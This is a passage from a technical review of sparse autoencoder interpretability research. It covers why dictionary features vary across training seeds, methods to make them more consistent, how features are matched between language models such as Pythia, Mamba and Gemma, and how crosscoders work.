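Two SAEs of the same shape that start from the same seed begin with identical encoder vectors and directions. If training changes a direction only partly, the features in the same position in both SAEs will still resemble each other and may match, whatever they have learned. Nikita Balagansky, Ian Maksimov and Daniil Gavrilov matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers of a model. Paulo and Belrose think those positive results probably depend on the shared seed, but they did not measure how large the effect is.

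The problem is less direct for two models of different widths, because their SAEs cannot begin with the same vectors. But researchers can't measure how much features depend on the seed from a collection with only one seed, so those who use Gemma Scope to compare models have to train additional SAEs to get a baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found that between 48% and 68% of the features were stable, depending on the layer and the width.

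## Why a feature can vanish while its subspace recurs

When a dictionary feature has no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same model, the second SAE may have missed what the feature represents, or it may represent the same thing with different directions. Matching features one at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

### One plane, two sets of directions

Suppose that part of a model's activity varies within a plane. An SAE's activations are never negative, so two directions can reach only the points between them. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other can reach every point:

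(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

A second SAE could learn the same three directions turned by 60 degrees:

(0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87)

The first SAE reconstructs the point (0.87, 0.5) as 1.15 times its first direction plus 0.58 times its second. The second SAE reconstructs it as 1.15 times its first direction plus 0.58 times its third. Both reconstructions are exact and use two active features with the same total activation. If the data points lie evenly all around the plane, the two dictionaries have the same loss, so the training objective favours neither, a situation called basis ambiguity.

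Each direction in the first set is 60 degrees away from two directions in the second set and opposite the third. The highest cosine between the sets is therefore 0.5, so no feature has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane.

A turn of 60 degrees is the worst case. Any turn below about 46 degrees leaves the best cosine above 0.7, so the features would still match about three times in four after a random turn. With four or more evenly spaced directions in the second dictionary, every direction in the plane would have a match. So if features almost never reappear, either they lie in regions with more than two dimensions, where directions have more room to differ, or there must be some other cause.

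The example also shows where the uniqueness theorem used by Song and colleagues stops applying. With k active features, the theorem requires any 2k features to be linearly independent. With two active features, any four must be independent, which is impossible if three of them lie in a plane. With 64 active features, the condition fails whenever n + 1 features share an n-dimensional subspace, for any n up to 127.

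### The geometry of unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable features occupy, using the effective rank:

ER = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k), with p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

The singular values σ_k measure how far a group of directions extends along each of a set of perpendicular axes. A group that extends equally along n axes has an effective rank of n. Larger groups tend to extend along more axes, so the researchers compared samples of equal size.

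The effective rank of the unstable features was 0.59 to 0.65 of the stream's 768 dimensions, depending on how strict the definition of "unstable" was. For stable features it was 0.80 to 0.81. Unstable features occupy a smaller region, but it still has 450 to 500 effective dimensions, far more than the two of a plane.

The next question was whether this region is the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues took the r main axes of the unstable features in SAE a, projected the unstable features of SAE s onto them, and calculated how much of their squared length remained:

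EV(a → s) = ‖P_a X_s‖² / ‖X_s‖²

Here the columns of X_s are the feature directions of SAE s, and P_a is the projection onto the axes from SAE a. The axes found with one seed accurately described both the stable and unstable features found with other seeds.

A linear classifier gave a similar result. It was trained to identify one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, and it did almost as well on another SAE. Its F1 score was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most 10% of runs. Labeling every feature unstable would give an F1 score of only about 0.2.

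These tests show that unstable features from different runs point into the same region. It is less certain that they represent the same information, because two independent samples from one elongated cloud of directions would also have similar main axes.

### A synthetic test

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could make features unstable, using data generated from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspace the SAEs learned for them was more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

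Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the low figure. If the threshold was again 0.7, a few well-spaced directions in each SAE would have been enough to match any direction in the plane. The SAEs may have used very few units for the plane, or learned directions that lie partly outside it.

The 20 features were still detectable in the data. The researchers selected data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contribution of the other active features, and sorted what remained into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. But when they put these centres into the dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve. Training the SAE to reconstruct the data more accurately would therefore not have led it to the true features.

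Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows only that a shared low-dimensional subspace is sufficient to make individual features unstable. It does not prove that every unstable feature in a real language model arises this way.

### Local optima and feature splitting

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima. This is compatible with basis ambiguity, since both dictionaries in the plane example are optima. But local optima can also differ in quality, and then better training would remove some of the disagreement, which it would not do in the plane example. Local optima also don't explain why the disagreement is so large. Paulo and Belrose write that one might have expected different optima to share more features than they did.

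Another possible cause is feature splitting, in which one dictionary has a single general feature where another has several specific ones. For example, one SAE may have a feature for punctuation marks and another may have separate features for commas and full stops. Suppose the general feature points along p and the comma feature along p + c, with c perpendicular to p. Their cosine is

1 / √(1 + r²), with r = ‖c‖ / ‖p‖

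so they stop matching at 0.7 once the part specific to commas is slightly longer than the shared part. Two SAEs of the same size could split different features and so end up with unmatched features on both sides.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features have a natural smallest unit. They trained "meta-SAEs" on the directions of another SAE and found that its features often decompose into combinations of features from a smaller SAE. They conclude that dictionary features are not atomic, and suggest that researchers either look for other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

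This is good evidence that the level of detail depends on dictionary size. It is weaker evidence about the effect of changing the seed. Nearly all features in the same paper had a counterpart when dictionary size stayed the same, so splitting evidently does not force two runs to produce different features.

Paulo and Belrose also considered a related effect called absorption. A feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature covers that word. They found no evidence of absorption in their SAEs, though the available test was not designed for SAEs on feed-forward layers. Longer training is known to increase absorption, but it made their SAEs agree more with each other.

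### Concepts without a single direction

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that each concept has one direction. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, ages and colours vary along smooth curves or surfaces. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect the model's output.

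An SAE can represent a curve in two main ways. A few features can span the flat subspace that contains the curve, with the same features active along its whole length, or many features can each cover a short stretch, like tiles. Both ways allow many equally good solutions, because the spanning directions can rotate and the tiles can shift along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why different seeds give different but equally valid features.

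The five kinds of SAE trained on Llama did something in between. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than its subspace has dimensions, and the features overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

These experiments compared SAEs of different kinds, sparsity levels and sizes, not different seeds, so the explanation for seed dependence is an inference from the geometry. It also fits the typical unstable features in GPT-2 poorly, because those mostly respond to spelling, whereas years, temperatures and colours are the kind of meaning stable features tend to represent. Spelling may also occupy a multidimensional region, but these experiments did not examine it.

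If Bhalla and colleagues are right, researchers should compare groups of features across seeds, which requires a way to find the groups. Cosine similarity did not work, because features that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. A statistical model of which features tend to activate together or exclude each other separated the groups for colours, days and temperatures much better.

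### Methods that raise consistency

If several dictionaries are equally good, an extra rule can make every run produce the same one. In the pooling method of Gerasimov and colleagues, the rule is to start a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often in earlier runs. The method needed only a modest number of source SAEs. The resulting SAE performed about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests. It did slightly better when a single feature had to detect a concept (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier (0.258 against 0.269).

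They also tried changing the loss to give more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so the ordinary loss may give them too little weight. The change reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

**Archetypal SAEs.** Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the dictionary to the data. In the version they recommend, the dictionary is

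D = WC + Λ

C contains 32,000 typical activation vectors, each the centre of a cluster in the data. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of these vectors. Λ allows a small correction. On DINOv2, an image model, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE that reconstructed the activations about equally well.

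Part of this agreement may come from initialization. In the published pseudocode, W begins as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each feature starts at a particular cluster centre. Runs that use the same centres therefore start with the same dictionary, much like the Gemma Scope SAEs that share a seed. The method may also not carry over to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text activations.

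**Ordered SAEs.** Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, instead put the features in a fixed order. Their loss is

Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) · ‖x − x̂_ℓ‖²

where x̂_ℓ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ features only, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that cut-off. The first feature has to be useful alone, the first two have to be useful together, and so on. In the plane example, this would settle the first direction if the data extended further one way than the others. If the data were the same in every direction, the ambiguity would remain.

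In a test with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true features, against 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the early features of ordered SAEs were more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower.

A consistency score can be misleading. In another of their experiments, they gave two ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M the same starting weights and trained them on different text collections. The average matched cosine was about 0.8, probably because the later features, which receive little training signal, had hardly moved from where they started.

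*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines several SAEs into an ensemble instead of changing how each one is trained. In the simpler version, the SAEs differ only in their starting weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. Averaging them is equivalent to joining the SAEs' dictionaries and scaling down the activations. In boosting, the other version, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed.

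For ensembles of eight SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average best cosine across runs was 0.63 with averaging and 0.58 with boosting. A single SAE with as many features as the ensemble scored 0.27. But the score uses each feature's best match in any of four other runs, and each ensemble run contains eight SAEs. If a feature appears independently in a quarter of SAEs, it has a 68% chance of appearing in at least one of four single SAEs, but is almost certain to appear in at least one of 32. Averaging can therefore raise the score without making any one SAE more repeatable.

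Averaging also leaves near-duplicate features in the ensemble, which can cause problems in practice. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier by deleting 20 features, boosting worked best and averaging did worse than the single large SAE, possibly because copies of the deleted features remained in the averaged ensemble.

### Should dictionaries be consistent?

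Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency as a standard measure of SAE quality, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If features change with every run, researchers cannot easily replicate findings about them and must start interpreting them again each time. Researchers who steer a model or remove knowledge from it by changing a feature also assume that the feature is well defined. Song and colleagues answer the objection that circuits matter more than individual features by arguing that a circuit is hard to validate if its parts change from run to run.

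They also show that similar directions usually have similar meanings. They paired the features of two SAEs on Pythia-160M, then used language models to explain each feature and to rate how similar the paired explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. The 83% of pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while those with a cosine of about 0.1 or less scored 1.7. So for most features, an explanation written for one run would still be useful for another.

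Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". They describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activations into categories, which can be divided further. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to require a single correct decomposition, and their results are evidence against SAEs finding one.

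The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues reply that a dictionary can be one of many valid decompositions and still be more useful if everyone gets the same one. The prime meridian is likewise an arbitrary choice that is useful because map-makers share it.

Researchers differ more on what agreement between runs would show. In experiments with known features, Song and colleagues found that SAEs that agreed more with each other also matched the true features more closely. They therefore use consistency as a proxy for correctness when the true features are unknown. This reasoning assumes that the runs could have disagreed.

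In the plane example, researchers could require one direction to be (1, 0) and the other two to be 120 degrees away from it. Every run would then find the same three features, and the consistency score would be perfect, but only because of this requirement. The activations would be unchanged, and the set turned by 60 degrees would reconstruct them just as well. Wang, Quach and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their method, where the wrong order can suppress equally valid alternatives.

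A constraint can still accurately describe the network, but showing this requires a test that the constraint does not automatically pass. Fel and colleagues ran one on image models, using collages of four known objects. They measured how accurately the best single feature for each object indicated whether that object was in the picture. On DINOv2, the accuracy was about 0.95 for archetypal SAEs and 0.81 for TopK SAEs. Unlike the higher agreement between runs, this result supports the archetypal constraint, at least for pictures assembled from distinct objects.

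## Matching dictionary features between different language models

Retraining an SAE on the same model already changes many of its features, so a mismatch between the SAEs of two language models may have little to do with the models themselves.

### Two one-layer transformers

In an early comparison from 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers on the Pile that differed only in their random seed. Each had one layer and 512 neurons. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on each transformer, and for every feature of the first SAE, they found the feature of the second whose activations correlated with it most highly. The median of these best correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way.

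At a threshold of 0.7, slightly more than half of the features would therefore have a counterpart, while fewer than half of the neurons would have one even at 0.5. The number of candidates may explain some of this gap, since each feature's best match is chosen from 4,096 candidates and each neuron's from only 512. Bricken and colleagues also didn't compare against a second SAE on the same transformer, so the 0.72 doesn't show how much of the mismatch came from the network seed. They suggest that poorly matched features may have split differently in the two dictionaries, or that the two models may have learned different things.

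Two features can be active on the same tokens and still affect the model's predictions differently. This is easy to check in a one-layer model because a feature's direction translates almost directly into changes in the logits. The feature for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart, but the correlation between their effects on the logits was only 0.23. Both features made Arabic tokens more likely, but they also had small, apparently random effects on many other tokens, and these effects differed between the two features.

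Another pair of features responds to "pone" in the identifiers of articles from the journal PLOS ONE and predicts the full stop that follows. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token that both features made much more likely.

Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that ignores tokens that were never likely to come next. At each position j in the text, they calculated

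attribution_j = f(t_j) · v(t_{j+1})

where f(t_j) is the feature's activation on the current token and v(t_{j+1}) is its effect on the logit of the token that actually follows. Pairs with similar activations usually had similar attributions too, so they were helping to predict the same tokens. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the attribution is zero wherever the feature is inactive.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes comparing models that differ only in their random seed as "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for", and it also looks for similar features in earlier research. It found reports of neurons for hexadecimal numbers, text in capitals and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in one-layer models with a different activation function. Its features for places such as Canada and Australia resembled neurons in a model trained on images and text,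 but it found no clear equivalent of that model's emotion neurons. A search like this can show that certain features appear in very different networks, but not what share of features do.

### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared two architectures, using a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and Pythia-160M, and included the reference points that the one-layer experiment lacked. Mamba is a type of language model without attention heads or separate feed-forward layers. It carries information forward in an internal state that it updates with each new token. Both models have a residual stream of 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12.

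They trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each of the roughly 295,000 Pythia features, they then found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer, using 1 million tokens of OpenWebText. They repeated this comparison with a second Pythia model, trained with a different seed and data order, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

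| Compared with Pythia's features | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | Dictionary seed | 0.81 |
| SAEs on another Pythia run | Dictionary and network seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | Dictionary, network seed and architecture | 0.74 |

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

The average for Mamba is 0.26 below a perfect correlation. Retraining the SAEs alone accounts for 0.19 of this, a new network seed for another 0.05, and the new architecture for 0.02. By this measure, most of the disagreement between the two models' dictionaries would exist even if the models were identical. This breakdown is approximate, because the effects of the three changes need not add up. The figure for architecture may also be too low, because Mamba's 24 SAEs provided twice as many candidates as Pythia's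 12, which probably raised the best correlations slightly.

Individual features also vary around these averages. For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues subtracted its highest correlation with any feature in the other Pythia model from its highest correlation with any Mamba feature. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features, and 90% fell between −0.22 and 0.14. Changing the architecture therefore makes little difference to most features but noticeably affects some.

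By contrast, the correlations between Pythia's neurons and the most comparable units in Mamba showed almost no sign of similarity. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba has hardly any equivalent of a feed-forward neuron, so this baseline was likely to be low. Pythia and GPT-2, which are both transformers, do have some matching neurons.

Features matched at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 3 of Pythia was most likely to have its best match around layer 6 of Mamba. When Wang and colleagues looked for matches to Mamba's features in Pythia instead, the correlations were somewhat higher, which they attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple features in early layers. They repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, which has a third architecture, and found similar but slightly lower correlations. They don't know whether the architecture or the training of the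 SAEs caused the difference.

### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features from 1, for a feature that responds to one token such as an opening parenthesis, to 5, for one with a broad theme such as "feelings of togetherness". Simpler features had better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia model. Correlations also fell in later layers, where features tend to be more complex. Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable pattern, so some of the unmatched features may be noise from training.

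The 30% of features with near-perfect matches mostly respond to single tokens. They are the least informative about convergence, because Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training text. Matches between complex features are harder to interpret, because two features with the same theme can still have a low correlation.

This penalty can't be the only reason that complex features match poorly between networks. It should also apply to two SAEs on the same model, but the link between complexity and correlation was weaker there. Some of the additional mismatch probably comes from real differences between the networks, or at least from differences in how strongly they represent the same theme.

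The size of the text sample is another limitation. A feature that activates once per 100,000 tokens does so only about ten times in a million. One of the roughly 590,000 Mamba features could match those few activations by chance, and Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for this. Some rare features may therefore look better matched than they are.

### The same algorithm with different parts

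*Zoom In* proposed that circuits, as well as features, recur across models. Wang and colleagues tested this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model predicts "B". Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. One brings information about the previous token to each position, and the other uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "A" and copy it.

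To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sequence and on a copy with a different "B". They then replaced one layer's state in the first run with the state from the second and measured how much the correct token's logit fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the logit by 8 to 10 on average, depending on the distance between the two "A" tokens. Replacing it in layer 20 had a weaker effect, and replacing it in most other layers had little effect.

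Further replacements showed how the information reaches layer 17. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "A" and "B" and writes the result into the state at the token after "B". Mamba could have written the result at "B" itself, and Wang and colleagues don't know why it does so one position later.

Both architectures therefore store a token together with its predecessor and later look it up. This is evidence of algorithmic universality in Gurnee and colleagues' sense, that networks reach the same output by the same steps. The experiment replaced states rather than features, so it isn't evidence that matching features carry out those steps. Wang and colleagues also note that they compared the two circuits only qualitatively.

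### Are matched features arranged alike?

Lan and colleagues used SVCCA and RSA to test whether features that have a match in the other model are arranged the same way in both models. They did not try to count how many features recur.

The pairing uses only activations and the scoring uses only the SAEs' decoder weights, so a high score is not built into the method.

Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and an RSA score of 0.195, against about 0.0004. Across the models tested, middle layers had the most similar arrangements of features, and the first layer had no significant similarity to any other layer. Scores were also very low when one of the models had random weights.

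The scores of 0.70 and 0.195 differ so much partly because they measure different things. SVCCA can stretch and recombine the dimensions of each space before comparing them, while RSA compares the distances as they are. In a large dictionary, most directions are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are almost the same, and small errors can change their ranking. Even Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version had an RSA score of only 0.25, although their SVCCA score was 0.84. A low RSA score is therefore not strong evidence that two models differ.

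Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features whose top-activating tokens share a subject. The table gives SVCCA scores for two pairs of layers, with the average score for shuffled feature pairings in parentheses.

| Subject | Pythia-70m layer 3 and Pythia-160m layer 5 | Features | Gemma 1 2B layer 12 and Gemma 2 2B layer 14 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) | 228 |
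| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 126 | 0.54 (0.07) | 105 |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 46 | 0.30 (0.11) | 51 |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 32 | 0.39 (0.17) | 21 |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 31 | 0.66 (0.15) | 36 |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 24 | 0.60 (0.12) | 35 |

Every group except countries in Gemma (p = 0.07) scored significantly higher than it did with shuffled partners. The groups also scored higher than random sets of features of the same size, so group size alone doesn't explain the similarity. But the highest score in the table, 0.83 for emotions, is based on only 24 features. Small groups are easier to align by chance, which is why the shuffled scores rise as the groups get smaller.

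### A selected minority of features

These scores cover only the pairs left after filtering. Lan and colleagues removed pairs for punctuation, spaces or padding and pairs without a shared keyword among their top tokens. They usually also removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and cases where several features had the same partner.

Typically about 20% of pairs remained. For a Gemma SAE with 16,384 features, this would leave about 3,300 pairs, and the score excludes the other 13,000 features. Many of those could have no counterpart without lowering the score, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of features recur.

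The 20% also isn't a recurrence rate. The researchers used only 22,500 tokens of text for Gemma, 30,000 for Pythia and 10,000 for Llama, too few for many rare features to become active. The keyword rule may also exclude features that respond to a context rather than to particular words. Both problems bias the share downward as an estimate of recurrence. But a pair could pass with a correlation far below the thresholds in other studies, which biases it upward.

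The filter had a large effect in an experiment on a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Two SAEs trained on this model with different seeds had an SVCCA score of 0.73. Removing feature pairs that responded to full stops and padding raised the score to 0.94, whereas removing pairs for randomly chosen tokens made no difference. The filter therefore removes the features that line up worst, so the unfiltered score better describes the whole dictionary.

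The scores also depend heavily on the SAEs, as a comparison of several experiments shows:

| Comparison | Share of pairs kept | SVCCA score |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model, two dictionary seeds | 61% or 80%, depending on the direction of matching | 0.94 |
| Pythia-70m, two dictionary seeds, average for the same layer | About 2–4% | 0.376 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | About 50% | 0.84 |
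| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, layers 11 and 21 | Typically about 20% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.3 |

Two SAEs on the same Pythia model score much lower than SAEs on two different Gemma models, so the score doesn't measure only how much two models have in common. Lan and colleagues trained those Pythia SAEs themselves on 100 million tokens, whereas the public Pythia SAEs in their main experiments were trained on 8.2 billion. They attribute the small number of surviving pairs to this shorter training.

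The Gemma and Llama comparisons have no such reference for the dictionary seed, so they can't show whether 0.70 is close to the maximum for those SAEs. The low Llama score could also come from differences in the SAEs' size and sparsity rule.

The matching rule can also change the SVCCA score. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, the score was 0.03 when several features could share a partner and 0.35 when each partner was unique. In some comparisons, matched pairs had a fairly high average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score near 0.03, so features can evidently activate on the same tokens without being arranged similarly in the two models.

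The choice of models is also narrow. Apart from the controls, both models in each pair come from the same developer and use the same tokenizer. An instruction-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so a match between those two doesn't show that separate training runs converge. The results are good evidence that related models arrange some of their shared features in similar ways, but they can't show how common such features are.

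### Are features the same up to a random rotation?

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* and in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*. According to McCann, networks with the same architecture and task have the same features, and their residual streams differ effectively by a uniformly random rotation. If this is right, researchers could find the rotation once and use one network's dictionary on another.

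McCann studied a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, and nine public Pythia-70m models with different seeds. An SAE trained on one Pythia model reconstructed the others' activations very poorly. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative at most of them, meaning that the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation vector.

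McCann then ran two networks on the same text and fitted the rotation that brings their activations closest together:

R = argmin ‖A₂O − A₁‖, over all orthogonal matrices O

The rows of A₁ and A₂ are the two networks' activation vectors on the same tokens, with each network's average subtracted. After this rotation, the first network's SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance in the second network's activations.

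This recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks, because the SAE can reconstruct almost anything with the right mean and covariance, whether or not the same features are active on the same text. When McCann tested the bracket model's SAE on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, it explained 94% to 98% of their variance, compared with about 98% to 99% for rotated activations from the other networks.

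A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. It also raised the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%.

Unlike the other comparisons, this design applies the same SAE to both networks, so the dictionary seed cannot cause a mismatch. It also compares each feature with itself rather than with the best match among thousands of candidates, which avoids inflating the correlations.

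The results do not support the claim that features are the same up to rotation. If they were, the correlations after rotation would be close to 1, not 0.25 to 0.44. McCann acknowledges a difference that rotation does not remove but describes it as small, which is hard to reconcile with these correlations. A more flexible map might match the features better. McCann cites work by Alan Chen and colleagues, who transferred SAEs between language models of different sizes with affine maps, which can stretch and shift the activations as well as rotate them.

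The quality of the SAEs may also have lowered the correlations. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in total. *Neighbor Crowding* found few stable features even at 50 million tokens, so features from only 65,000 tokens may not be representative.

McCann also trained separate SAEs on the different Pythia models and compared their directions without any rotation. These directions should not match, but at the intermediate layers their average best cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann presents this as the standard evidence for universality and argues that it hides the failure of the encoders.

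The two findings are hard to reconcile. A random rotation would leave the directions of matching features almost perpendicular. The best cosine between one direction and 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions would be only about 0.16, so an average above 0.9 must have some other cause.

The SAEs may have shared a starting seed, as those in Gemma Scope do, and changed little during their short training. McCann does not report whether they shared a seed, so this is a guess. Retraining them from different seeds would be a simple check.

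McCann also attributes the comparison of decoder directions to Bricken and colleagues and to Lan and colleagues, but Bricken and colleagues matched features across their two transformers by activation correlation, and Lan and colleagues chose scores that rotation does not affect. The encoder failure is a valid warning against comparing raw directions, but it doesn't undermine those two studies.

**How random the rotation is.** Part of the evidence for randomness is that the distance between R and the identity matrix I averaged 31.99. For a random rotation in d = 512 dimensions, one expects about √(2d), or 32. This distance depends on only one property of R, since

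‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Many matrices that are not random have a sum near zero. McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference.

That makes a random-looking rotation more plausible, but it doesn't show that the features are the same. The fitting procedure always returns a rotation, even for two unrelated sets of activations. Noise largely determines the result along dimensions where activations hardly vary. So the rotation fitted between two networks with different features could also look random.

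McCann recommends applying the rotation to steering vectors before using them on another network. In the reported experiments, unrotated vectors did not transfer properly between the Pythia models. McCann predicts that rotating them will improve transfer, but the experiments do not yet confirm this.

The evidence comes from comparing networks that share an architecture and width, with at most 70 million parameters. McCann notes that models above 10 billion parameters remain untested, and would consider the hypothesis refuted if rotation failed to improve reconstruction between two models of that size. This test would be easy to pass, because matching the overall distribution of activations can improve reconstruction even when individual features differ. Measuring how well individual features correlate after rotation would be a stricter test.

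### Models with less in common

Mamba and RWKV have different developers from Pythia but share its tokenizer and training text. Dravid and colleagues changed the architecture, tokenizer and training text together when they compared neurons across model families, but these comparisons and those of Lan and colleagues did not. Dravid and colleagues averaged activations between shared token boundaries, which should work for dictionary features too, since the method needs only a list of activations for each unit.

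*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared single-token features across models. It found no overlap in the exact tokens the features respond to, but 24% of the features corresponded in meaning. The lack of exact overlap does not necessarily contradict the near-perfect single-token matches between Pythia and Mamba. Fewer than 1% of features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B met this paper's definition of a single-token feature, and vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so two short lists of tokens could easily have none in common.

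Comparing models trained on different languages would be a more demanding test, because shared word patterns could no longer explain a match. In *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose training models with the same architecture and training budget on one language each. They would then train an SAE on each model and match the features by activation correlation. Features that recur would be candidates for general regularities of language.

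Finding positions to compare is difficult because a sentence and its translation differ in length and word order. Averaging over whole sentences would solve this for features that track a topic, but would lose much of the information about grammar. The abstract describes a plan and reports no match rates.

Using one dictionary for both models from the start could also make matching unnecessary. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that crosscoders avoid matching by tying the dictionaries together, and *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single feature dictionary for several language models.

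## One dictionary trained on several models

When researchers train a single dictionary on several models at once, feature 500 is the same feature in every model, so they don't have to match features afterward. They still have to measure how well one set of features can reconstruct all the models' activations, and whether each feature is useful in more than one model.

### How a crosscoder works

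The most common dictionary of this kind is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced for comparing layers as well as models. Suppose that models A and B process the same token and produce the activation vectors x^A and x^B. Each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds the two results before applying ReLU:

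f = ReLU(W_enc^A · x^A + W_enc^B · x^B + b_enc)

Each feature therefore has only one activation per token, which both models share. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds its vector from those shared activations:

x̂^A = W_dec^A · f + b^A and x̂^B = W_dec^B · f + b^B

Training minimises both reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty:

L = ‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

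Here d_i^A and d_i^B are the directions of feature i in the two models. Because these are separate vectors, the models can have different widths, and it doesn't matter if one model's residual stream is a rotated version of the other's.

The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature. The relative decoder norm is

R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the feature contributes equally to both reconstructions, so researchers call it shared. A value near 1 makes it exclusive to A, and a value near 0 makes it exclusive to B. Some papers use another scale from 0 to 1, on which the difference between the lengths is divided by the larger one:

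Δ_i = ½ · [1 + (‖d_i^A‖ − ‖d_i^B‖) / max(‖d_i^A‖, ‖d_i^B‖)]

A feature whose direction is twice as long in A scores 0.67 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second, so the same threshold means different things in different papers.

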